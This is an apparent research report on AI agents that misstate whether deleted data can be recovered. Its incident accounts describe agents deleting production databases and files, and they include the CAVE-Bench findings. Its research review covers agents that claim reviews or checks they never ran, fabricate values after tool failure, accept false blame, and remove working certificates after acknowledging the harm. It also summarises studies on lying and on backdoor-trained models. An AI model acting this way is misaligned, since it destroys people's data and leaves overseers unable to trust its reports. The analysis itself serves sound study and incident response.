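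The command deleted the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of records. It also deleted the database's automated snapshots, which Grigorev had been counting on as backups. The snapshots were real copies, but Terraform could delete them along with the database. PocketOS's backups at Railway had the same weakness.

Amazon's support staff helped to restore the data within about a day. According to the AI Incident Database's *Claude Code Agent Reportedly Deleted DataTalks.Club Production Infrastructure, Database, and Snapshots*, they used a snapshot, so at least one copy had survived that Grigorev could not see. He had wrongly believed that his own snapshots would survive the deletion of the database. Neither account mentions any claim by the agent about backups, and the agent had advised keeping the sites apart, which would have limited the damage. Both accounts draw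 on Grigorev's own post-mortem, and he put much of the blame on himself for relying too heavily on the agent.

### Copies that cannot be restored

A tool can offer an undo function that does not work. In another post on Google's forum, *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user reports that an agent's command for rewriting source files left dozens of them empty, and that Antigravity's Undo button did not restore their contents. The user does not quote the agent as saying that Undo would work, so the misleading promise here was the button itself. The user asks Google to make Undo reliable or have the tool report why a restoration failed. This is one user's account, but it resembles the failed "revert" and "undo" functions in the public reports that Hapuarachchi graded.

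An agent can also be right about a restoration by luck. A commenter on frontpage posted part of a session in which Claude deleted a program's main source file while tidying up, wrote "Let me restore the file", and ran an undo command in the version-control tool jj. The commenter considered this the wrong command. It more or less worked only because the user had told the agent to save the project's state after every command, which preserved a version from just before the deletion.

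An AI agent probably did not cause the loss of a Swedish television series in October 2026, although the incident is sometimes described that way. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, repeats this account as fact, under a subheading that gives the broadcaster's different explanation. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error had deleted the series and that no AI was involved, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4's finding is better supported than Aftonbladet's report, though it is the broadcaster's own account and nobody has published the evidence behind it.

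TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. She did not say whether it had never run or had produced a copy that nobody could restore. The people responsible presumably believed they had a working backup, and no agent had told them so.

"The material is safe" was true only of the raw footage, because the finished episodes were gone. Lindqvist said that since the footage had survived, there was "no problem" apart from the lost time. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's figure of hundreds of days of work, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027 so that editors could cut the series again.

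### What the agents actually said

| Case | What was wrong with the copy | Who stated or held the falsehood | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Apparently no destination folder | The agent stated it | One user's report and log |
| Antigravity, "Accept all" | No files on disk | The agent stated it | One user's post |
| Copilot | Too little of the file in context | The agent stated it | One user's comment |
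| ChatGPT | Probably never existed | The chatbot stated it | One user's account to the press |
| Claude Opus 5 | Backup thought to be in the wrong place | The agent acted on it | One user's post |
| 48,000 files | Test copy not separate; Git history destroyed too | The agent acted on it | One user's post, now deleted |
| DataTalks.Club | Snapshots destroyed with the database | The operator believed it | The operator's post-mortem |
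| Antigravity, Undo | Undo did not restore the files | The tool's interface implied it | One user's post |
| Television edit | Backup failed, cause unclear | People believed it; no AI involved, according to TV4 | The broadcaster's statement |

When an agent or chatbot made the false claim itself, the claim was about its own recent work or the contents of its context. None is known to have falsely told an operator that a scheduled backup or a provider's snapshot existed. Such cases may go unreported, because people who lose data tend to post the deletion and the apology and may leave out an earlier assurance. Still, the evidence for false safety claims about ordinary backups is much thinner than the number of deletion stories suggests. The general reasons why agents make claims without checking them apply to claims about backups as well as claims about their own work or context.

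An operator can test a claim that data is safe before acting on it. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* (2026) demonstrates one way to test whether content has been preserved, but cautions that the demonstration does not authorise anyone to delete the source files.

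## Why agents state what they have not checked

A false recovery claim can be a lie, a confabulation, an unverified assumption or an error based on misleading evidence. The operator reads the same sentence in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, current documentation would correct an agent that relied on an old manual but would not stop an agent from lying.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

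A false statement is not necessarily a lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit as output that misrepresents what a system knows and is intended both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and does not admit it. It does not choose the false report for its effect on anyone, even though the result looks like a cover-up.

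As in the Replit case, an investigator who calls a recovery claim a lie needs evidence that the model had the correct information. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) looks for such evidence by pressuring a model to lie, then asking about the same thing three times without pressure. If the unpressured answers contradict the first one, the model probably lied. An investigator could similarly ask an agent, in neutral terms, whether a rollback covers the database. However, Shkolnikov objects to inferring earlier beliefs from later answers, because every new question changes the text the model is working from.

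The investigator also needs evidence that the model favoured the falsehood because it would mislead. Shkolnikov tested this with two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in a simulated trading firm where the model had received an inside tip. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, Gemma's preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points stronger than when the manager did, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. Phrasing the question negatively shrank these differences to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

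*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for wrong answers that persist however the question is worded, because the model lacks the knowledge. The details can still vary from one answer to the next. Shkolnikov told the two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten, since the transcript had never contained a choice. When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the transcript beforehand, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. So if an investigator reruns a session several times and the agent gives a new technical reason each time, the reasons probably did not come from the transcript.

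Rerunning a session can also reveal that a false claim came up by chance, because models usually pick each word partly at random from the most likely candidates. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, models answered yes-or-no questions about a log they had just read. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, even though the models usually gave the true answer a higher probability.

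An unverified assumption is usually more stable. The agent applies a rule that normally holds, and the transcript contains no call testing whether it holds in this case. In an honest error, the agent runs a relevant check, recorded in the transcript, but the result is misleading. For example, an agent that concluded from PocketOS's empty dashboard that no backups existed would have made an honest error.

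| Kind of false claim | Behavioural sign | Possible internal sign |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The agent gives the true answer without pressure, and favours the false one more when the listener does not know the truth | Signs of conflict with what the model knows |
| Confabulation | Nothing in the transcript supports the details, which may change when someone reruns the session | Weak recall of the subject |
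| Unverified assumption | No call tests the premise, and the agent drops the claim once it checks | None established; may look like normal recall |
| Honest error from misleading evidence | A relevant result supports the claim, and correcting that result changes the claim | None established; the fault is in the evidence |

The internal signs are much less certain than the behavioural ones. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained one small model to give wrong answers on a trigger although it had learned the right ones, and another to give the same wrong answers without ever learning the right ones. The amount of internal activity outside each model's eight strongest patterns was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher in the model that had learned the right answers. This is a single author's work on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and most of the lies were ones the models had been instructed to tell. In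 the smallest off-the-shelf model, ordinary hallucinations also raised the measure.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal signals mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored knowledge, and that a false answer built on real associations produces signals much like those of a true one. An agent that recalled an outdated rule about rollbacks might therefore show internal signals similar to those of an agent that was right. Operators usually can't inspect a commercial model's internal activity, so in an incident they have to rely on the transcript.

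### Five routes to a false claim

In the simplest case, an agent states something it has not checked because it lacks the tool to check it. For example, an operator asks whether a deleted database can be recovered. The agent can run commands and query the database, but it has no tool that lists the provider's backups. It still has to reply, and its training included a lot about databases in general and perhaps about an older version of the product. A dropped table is often gone unless somebody made a backup, so the agent readily answers "irreversible", stating the general rule as a fact about this customer's system.

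*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* describes confabulation as particularly evident when a model's training data ends before the relevant information appeared, so research supports the general mechanism. The explanation that confabulation produced the Replit agent's claim is an inference from the age of the rollback feature and the company's statement about missing documents. Grading that rewards guessing may make models more prone to confabulation.

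The agent may instead misread the result of a tool call, as experiments have shown directly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests for information that a model could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool return something unusable. They based their main results on the 688 requests that clearly fell within the tool's stated purpose. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value the result could not support or gave a false reason for withholding one, whatever the model intended.

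Under a typical workplace prompt, the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of answers were dishonest. The rate across all types of failure was 14.1%, and it fell to 0.87% when the researchers added one sentence requiring the model to say, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. The model could apparently recognise most of the failures but needed a prompt to report them. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, so newer models may do better, though three other models made the same kind of error.

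In the Gemini CLI case, the agent apparently treated a failed command as a success and then relied on a folder that did not exist. Vanlightly calls this "internal model drift", meaning that the agent's picture of the system no longer matches its real state and each later step builds on the mistake. A backup job that reports success after writing an empty file could mislead an agent in the same way.

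An agent can also report that no backup exists because its search found none. A list of snapshots may come back empty because the agent searched the wrong account or lacks permission to see what is there. Sethi and colleagues included empty results among the failures they studied, and 8.1% of the answers to them were dishonest under the workplace prompt. They mention models reading missing data as zero or "none". The error has therefore been shown for ordinary data, at a fairly low rate, but only inferred for backups.

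The figures give less support to the idea that agents habitually invent obstacles. Only about one of the 688 answers under the workplace prompt, and about 12 under a neutral one, gave a false reason for withholding a value, such as a made-up policy or missing capability. When the models misreported, they nearly always supplied a value they did not have. A false claim that data is lost is closer to the rarer error, because it denies that something is available.

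A fourth possible cause is the agent's limited context. In a long session, the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Suppose the operator mentioned on the first day that a nightly copy goes to another server, and the summary left this out. When the operator asks about backups on the third day, the agent no longer has that fact and may give a general answer instead. Shkolnikov's guessing game supports part of this explanation. Both models recovered a secret choice in all 160 cases where the transcript contained it, and gave scattered answers where it did not. The experiment did not involve compaction or backups, so this cause is inferred.

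Finally, an operator's accusations may make an agent more likely to say that data cannot be recovered. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, argues that a model continues the conversation it is given, so one that reads a long account of its own failures becomes more likely to write as an incompetent assistant would. He infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin repeatedly pressed the Replit agent until it admitted to making things up. After the agent had confessed to destroying months of work, total loss may have been a more natural continuation than a simple recovery. Goedecke reports no experiment, and applying his argument to recovery claims is an inference. In related work, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* that agents accept blame for faults they did not cause.

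### Checks that never happened

"There are no backups" implies that somebody looked for them. Agents sometimes claim to have done work they never did, so an operator can't assume that anybody checked.

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 often claimed to have run code in tests where it had no tool for doing so. In one case it claimed to have used its own laptop, and it defended such claims when challenged. Transluce suggested several possible causes, including that the system discards the model's private reasoning after each reply, so the model can no longer read it when a user later asks about its method. Confabulation explains the laptop claim better than a deliberate lie does, because the claim brought the model no obvious benefit and a human programmer could have said the same thing truthfully.

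Missing context cannot explain every invented action. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context, and to report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. In just over half of the incomplete runs, the report explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in more than a quarter it did not mention the gap.

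The researchers compared each report with the record of the agent's tool calls, so they did not have to guess at the agent's intentions. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among GPT-5.6's misbehaviours.

The same pattern appears in tasks that change data. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success in simulated personal apps with the state of the apps' databases. Among systems that explicitly announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. Some agents only read the data and then announced that the task was done.

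An agent can also act on an observation it has invented. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a travel site without taking the snapshot it needed to read the page. The agent wrote that it could see the reservation details, then created two calendar events marked as confirmed. An agent that claims to see a backup without checking might likewise delete the original.

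### What models can report about themselves

If an agent says that no backup exists, an operator may ask whether it knew this or why it said so. The agent can give a useful answer only if it can introspect, meaning that it can report on its own internal states.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested at Anthropic whether a model can detect concepts planted in its internal activity. He recorded the activity pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and position.

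In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply. The model normally said the word was an accident, but if he had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier internal activity, it said the word was intended. This suggests that the model used its earlier internal state when explaining its reply. It also shows that a model can sincerely claim an intention that an experimenter put there.

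Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection. They added a condition in which they pushed the model towards a concept using only the prompt, without tampering with its internal activity. Four models still often reported tampering, which suggests that they detected something unusual without knowing what it was. The researchers could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, so their findings weaken his interpretation but do not refute his results.

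Later work leaves the question open. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) finds evidence that a model processes information about its internal state before it answers, which supports a limited, functional kind of introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites studies in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. It also cites work that attributed much of one such apparent advantage to similarity between models. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed. In one of its examples, models used hints planted in their prompts but usually did not acknowledge them in their written reasoning.

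Even on Lindsey's interpretation, models usually failed the test. Introspection could at most help an agent notice that it does not know whether a provider holds a backup. It could not establish whether the backup exists, since that is a fact about the provider's systems.

### What a confession is worth

After a loss, operators often ask the agent to explain its actions, and the answers can sound like first-hand accounts. The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume wrote "I guessed" and "I didn't verify". According to Fortune, the Replit agent admitted to panicking. Both agents were writing new text in answer to a question. Their statements may be true, but they are not records of what caused the deletions.

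Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* prints much of the PocketOS agent's message. The agent first quotes a rule against guessing, apparently from its instructions, and then says that it guessed. It may well have guessed, but the word was already in the rule it quoted. Gizmodo asks how anyone who has seen a chatbot make a major mistake could expect it to assign blame accurately.

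Some parts of the confession are easy to check against a full transcript, such as the agent's statements that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments. A transcript of the Replit agent's session could also confirm that its queries came back empty before it ran the destructive command, but not that it panicked, because no log entry corresponds to panic.

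Chatbots will even confess to things they never did. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on AI Weirdness, describes a new conversation in which the writer complained that ChatGPT had advised her company to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and explained that it had relied too heavily on "superficial traits". It gave an equally fluent explanation for bad advice about planting radishes, which it had not given either. An agent that can still read its transcript can check what it did, so the post's conclusion that all such apologies are meaningless goes too far in that case.

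Having the record in view helps a model detect false statements about what it did. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers told DeepSeek-V3 that it had preferred the response it had actually rejected. With its earlier answer still in the conversation, the model detected 99 of 100 switches. In one example where its original preference was weak, it accepted the switch and wrote a justification that contradicted its earlier reasoning.

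Shkolnikov found a similar limit on explanations. Once a model's choice was in the transcript, its explanation fit that choice, whether or not the stated reason had played any part in it. When Shkolnikov put both a choice and a reason into the transcript beforehand, the models gave that reason. A confession is therefore more credible when it matches a plan the agent wrote before the deletion. Pressure may make explanations worse. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that explanations given under pressure stay fluent but become less informative about the agent's real criteria.

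OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report broken instructions and unintended shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results from five tests of hallucination with a version of GPT-5. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and falsely admitted to hallucinating in another 11%, so about one admission in five was false. It hallucinated without admitting it in only 2.9% of cases, but models do not confess to errors they are unaware of, so an agent that trusted an outdated manual would not confess to the resulting error.

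### CAVE-Bench and false accusations

CAVE-Bench, which Mao and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether agents accept blame when someone wrongly faults their work, and damage correct work as a result. It does not test what agents say about recovering data. The lost-data cases also differ because the Replit and PocketOS agents really had deleted something.

The benchmark has 365 tasks in six domains, and every scored run reaches a correct state before the accusation. In some tasks the agent inherits the finished work along with saved evidence for it, and in others it does the work itself. In one example, an infrastructure lead blames a fault on a company website's approved security certificate. The project's history supports the certificate, but the fact that would settle the dispute is on the provider's dashboard, which the agent can't reach. The lead doesn't propose a fix.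 The agent should leave the certificate alone and ask for the missing evidence.

The accusation can come from a colleague, a forged notice, a project file, a misleading symptom or the agent's own inaccurate notes. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the full record of each run and judges whether the agent accepted blame and used the available evidence. The researchers measure damage separately by replaying a fixed set of later events. For the certificate, they replay 60 attempts to connect securely to the site, all of which fail if the agent has removed the certificate.

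The study ran 14 models in Claude Code. MiniMax-M2.7 damaged correct work most often, in 60.06% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 least often, in 12.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2%. In a task involving a certificate, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, then removed it anyway.

Accepting blame and causing damage did not always occur together. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted blame in only 3.53% of runs, well below its damage rate. Claude Opus 5 damaged work in 19.66% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited the evidence in the work's favour. Weaker models more often confessed and then acted on the confession. Damage rates also varied with the coding harness. Grok 4.5's was 27.3% in Claude Code and 43.14% in OpenCode.

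Agents were especially likely to act on accusations in project files. In 39.7% of those runs, the agent accepted the accusation and made the destructive change. Inaccurate notes in the agent's own history did comparatively little harm. This is mild evidence that errors introduced during compaction do not easily mislead agents, although the notes mostly raised doubts rather than asserting a false fact about a backup.

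The researchers tested three interventions on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 across four harnesses:

- **Evidence rule:** an instruction that the agent must present new, independently checkable evidence from the workspace before it reverses or deletes verified work.
- **Irreversible-action gate:** a block in the harness that stops destructive calls until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms a second time.
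- **Live-signal gate:** the same block, but active only when the recent transcript resembles a false confession or a failure to use evidence.

| Intervention | False-confession severity (0–100) | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.57 | 41.89% |
| Evidence rule | 16.32 | 13.15% |
| Irreversible-action gate | 21.62 | 11.91% |
| Live-signal gate | 17.09 | 10.82% |

The evidence rule cut false-confession severity, the average score for accepting blame, by about 57%. The live-signal gate prevented the most damage, reducing the share of damaging runs by about 74%. So a written rule can change what agents say as well as what they do. Mao and colleagues did not test whether a similar rule would stop agents from making unsupported claims about whether data can be recovered.

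The scoring appears reasonably sound. Human experts labelled 60 runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched their final labels for accepting blame in 85% of them. A larger weakness is that every accusation in the benchmark is false. An agent that rejected every complaint and changed nothing could avoid any penalty for accepting blame or causing damage, and would lose marks only if it failed to cite evidence for its decision. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the evidence rule would make agents slower to admit a real deletion.

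## How a wrong claim misleads the people handling an incident

An operator has to decide immediately whether to act on an agent's recovery claim, often with little other information, and can investigate later why the agent made it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work.

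### The decisions that depend on the claim

If the data was on a local disk, the most urgent decision is whether to stop using the disk, because any further writes, including the agent's own, can overwrite the deleted content. The operator also has to decide whether to copy the disk before anyone attempts a repair. In *Btrfs RAID Recovery & Filesystem Repair*, the data-recovery technician Rossmann explains that his firm first copies every drive in full and then extracts the data with read-only tools.

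If the data was in an online service, the urgent decision is whether to contact the provider before a retention window like Railway's or Apple's closes.

Rebuilding from an older copy and telling customers about the loss are both hard to undo, and both can usually wait a little longer. A false claim that data is lost can cause customers the same needless trouble that Crane's customers had when they rebuilt bookings that Railway restored a day later.

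| Decision | If the operator believes a false loss claim | If the operator believes a false safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stop writing to the disk? | Keeps using it, since there seems to be nothing left to protect | Keeps using it, since a backup seems to exist |
| Copy the disk before a repair? | Wipes or reuses the disk | Lets someone experiment on the only copy |
| Contact the provider? | Never asks | Asks after the retention window has closed |
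| Rebuild from an older copy? | Pays for a rebuild that a restoration would have made unnecessary | Starts late, when emails and other sources may have gone too |
| Tell customers? | Has them re-enter data that still exists | Reassures them, so they may discard their own records |

On a local disk, a false loss claim and a false safety claim can both lead someone to make the mistake of continuing to work. A false safety claim can also turn a small loss into a larger one if it leads someone to delete the original or the last partial copy. A false loss claim doesn't damage a copy by itself, and an operator who doubts it can still try to restore the data, as Lemkin did.

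A false claim that data is lost is also harder to discover than a false claim that it is safe, because nobody tests the claim once everyone has given up on recovery. People discover that a backup doesn't work when they try to use it, although by then the original may be gone. According to Tom's Hardware, Grigorev set up a periodic test of restoring the database after the DataTalks.Club deletion. Such a test can expose a bad backup while the original still exists.

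### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. Suppose that data is recoverable in 60% of incidents. The agent says "gone" in 30% of the recoverable cases and in 90% of the unrecoverable ones, and otherwise says that the data can be restored. Over 1,000 incidents, its answers would divide like this:

| True state of the data | Agent says "gone" | Agent says "recoverable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
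| Recoverable | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Not recoverable | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The data is recoverable in 180 of the 540 incidents in which the agent reports it as "gone". The claim is some evidence of loss, since it lowers the estimated chance of recovery from 60% to about 33%, but it is a poor reason to give up on recovering the data.

Suppose the data is worth $50,000, and an attempt to recover it costs $500, always works if the data is recoverable, and does no harm if it isn't. On average, the attempt pays if the chance of recovery exceeds 1%, since 1% of $50,000 is $500. If the chance is one third, the average gain is about $16,200 after the cost of the attempt. An operator who gave up all 540 times would save $270,000 and lose $9 million worth of recoverable data.

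Skipping an attempt that takes so little effort would be justified only if the chance of recovery after the agent says "gone" were below 1%. With the other figures unchanged, the agent would have to say "gone" in no more than about 0.6% of recoverable cases, instead of 30%. At the 30% rate, even if only 10% of losses were recoverable, the chance of recovery after "gone" would be 3.6%, still above the 1% threshold.

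The agent's "recoverable" claims are more reliable, but 40 of 460 (8.7%) are still wrong. Suppose the operator could save $500 by deleting a leftover copy, but would lose the full $50,000 if that copy turned out to be the only one. Deleting it would lose about $4,350 on average, far more than the $500 saved. A claim that is reliable enough to justify trying a restoration can therefore be far too unreliable to justify a deletion.

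### When an attempt can make things worse

The calculation changes if the attempt can destroy something. It then pays only if

*p* × *V* > *C* + *q* × *D*

where *p* is the chance of recovery, *V* the value of the lost data and *C* the cost of the attempt. The last term is the expected damage: *q* is the chance that the attempt destroys something else, and *D* is what that would cost.

Suppose a repair on the original disk has a 20% chance of ruining other files worth $100,000. The expected damage is $20,000, so the repair is worth attempting only if the chance of recovery exceeds 41%, and a one-third chance is no longer enough. If the operator spends $1,000 to copy the disk and repairs the copy instead, the original files are safe and the threshold falls to 3%.

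A recovery attempt can also destroy information that a better attempt would have used. daily.dev's *Case study recovery of a severely corrupted 12 TB multi device pool* summarises a case in which a power failure damaged the records of Btrfs, a system for organising files on disks. The standard repair command went into a loop of more than 46,000 writes and destroyed all the saved pointers to earlier versions of those records. The owner eventually recovered all but about 7.2 MB of 4.59 TB, but needed 14 purpose-built tools. Rossmann says his firm never runs that command because it can overwrite recoverable versions of the data.

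An operator who has let customers re-enter their data may lose the new records by rolling back to restore the old ones.

A mistaken diagnosis can also lead to more repair attempts. *SREGym* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents diagnose and repair faults in running software services. One agent, Stratus, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 3.82 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.88 when it was right. Across the agents tested, the rate of successful repair was 25 to 46 percentage points lower after a wrong first diagnosis. Harder faults may explain part of both differences, and the faults were not data losses. In a data-loss incident, though, extra attempts that write to the damaged disk could overwrite recoverable data.

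### How much people rely on confident advice

The closest studies, from programming and incident response, suggest that people correct an AI's errors well when they can see the evidence but badly when they have to judge by how plausible a claim sounds. None of the studies below tested whether people believe an agent that says data is gone.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each paired with an assertion, which is a line of code stating a condition that the function's result should meet. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases.

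Explanations in plain language did not help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. A technical reason like the one the Replit agent gave might make an operator more confident in the claim without making the claim more likely to be true.

Security analysts at Google did much better at correcting AI-written accounts of incidents. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise 50 closed incidents and recruited 18 analysts for a series of experiments. In 211 comparisons with the original human summaries, the analysts found factual errors in 42% of the AI's summaries and missing details in 35%. Some of the AI's summaries described remedial work that nobody had done.

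Analysts then edited AI drafts, and two colleagues who had not taken part compared the results with the original summaries. They preferred the edited versions 77% of the time and the originals 11%. The analysts had the full record of each incident and could see which statements contradicted it. That advantage did not depend on the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is old. An operator who reads "there are no backups" usually has no such record, because the evidence against the claim is in the provider's systems.

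Two other studies differ on how carefully people check the commands an AI suggests. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after reviewing them. The median time between a suggestion and the participant's message reporting the output was 23 seconds. However, a bad command in a competition does little harm.

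*ARGUS* (2026), which evaluates a tool for diagnosing faults in server clusters, reports that engineers at one industrial site verify each suggested command before running it. The researchers interviewed only six engineers, all assessing a tool developed in their own organisation. These engineers might still accept a false claim that data is lost, because they would have no command to check.

In the survey of developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 75.9% of respondents said they had received outdated answers that an AI stated confidently. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Those who read more carefully were less likely to accept confident answers with little inspection, but all of this is self-reported.

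Wrong advice can also waste time. For example, a false claim that data is safe can send an operator looking for a backup that isn't there. In the debugging experiment in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without AI solved more tasks correctly than those with it. Some participants got caught in "hallucination loops", following wrong advice that could never have led to a solution.

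### Evidence from other fields

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an AI that keeps giving wrong answers. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time.

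Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the consistently right one did no better, at 38%. An operator who stops looking when an agent reports that data is gone also gets no feedback. If the agent is wrong, the operator doesn't find out and has no reason to be more sceptical next time.

AI advice may also make people less willing to leave a question unanswered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, and participants could decline to answer. The AI nearly always got these questions wrong. In one experiment, participants declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it.

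In another of these experiments, access to the AI raised participants' average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, although they gave fewer correct answers. Small rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped only a little. Operators may be more careful, since a lost database matters much more than a film question. Still, "we don't know yet" is often the most accurate answer early in an incident, and a fluent claim from the agent may discourage people from saying it.

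Time pressure probably makes this worse. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, reviews an experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction at the start of a task. People who had more time were more likely to adjust far enough away from a wrong prediction. The participants were not experts in the task, so an experienced operator may behave differently.

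People may also respond differently to an agent that abstains. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal-finance decision with one that sometimes withheld advice and explained that it would. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while those who didn't tended to accept less. If this carries over to incidents, an agent that admits it does not know whether a backup exists may gain credibility with a database administrator but lose it with a beginner.

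### Agents that found overlooked copies

Agents can also search through more files than a person has the time or patience for. In May 2026, a bitcoin owner known as cprkrn regained access to about $400,000 after 11 years. After trying passwords on a wallet file without success, he gave Claude the contents of his old college computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin trader recovers $400,000 using Claude AI after losing wallet password*, Claude found a wallet backup from December 2019 among the files.

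HotHardware's *Claude AI Helps Trader Recover $400,000 in Bitcoin Trapped Since 2015* describes an owner who already had the right password written down but needed the right file to use it on. It cites recovery experts who called the work "more of a forensics sorting" than a cryptographic breakthrough. Many other data losses also require sorting through old files.

Users may also forget the copies in coding agents' session logs. The programmer Willison (2026) lost a prototype when his computer crashed, then found that the code was still in Claude Code's logs and that the agent could extract it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, recovered almost all of a lost content editor for dextermiguel (2026) by replaying archived Claude sessions. He estimates that doing this by hand would have taken him hours or days.

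Sometimes the agent that recovers the work also caused the loss. In the discussion of rikk3rt's recovery tool, a commenter reports that an AI ran `git clean`, which deletes files that Git isn't tracking, and that Claude Code eventually found all the lost changes in its own logs. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, buildersitch reports getting most of a project's files back after guiding the agent for a few hours, but the first attempt did not restore the Git history. An agent that announced a full recovery at that point would have made a false safety claim about the history.

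The most difficult recovery involved a 41 TB Btrfs file system that two operating systems had been using at once for ten months without anyone noticing. Its owner, Mloduchowski (2026), reports in *Mounted* that every standard recovery tool failed. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out what had happened, found a second, intact record of changes that the file system no longer pointed to, and redirected the file system to it. The model also rebuilt 19 damaged blocks of metadata, and no data was lost. An agent that had stopped when the standard tools failed could easily have called the data unrecoverable.

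Most of these accounts come from the owners, and people are more likely to write about a remarkable recovery than a failed one, so the accounts don't show how often agents succeed. But the owners could check the agents' claims by opening the recovered files or spending the bitcoin. An agent can search old logs and backups without changing them, which is close to the harmless attempt in the worked example. Mloduchowski's agent took a greater risk by writing about 320 KB directly to the damaged file system. Vanlightly's doubts about letting a disoriented agent attempt repairs are a good reason to let an agent search freely but make it repair only a copy.

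## What counts as evidence for a claim about recovery

One usable copy proves that data is recoverable, but the claim that nothing can be recovered is true only if no usable copy exists anywhere, including places the agent cannot see. If Claude had found no wallet backup among the files from bitcoin owner cprkrn's old computer, there could still have been one on a forgotten disk or in an old online account.

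### When "not found" justifies "no"

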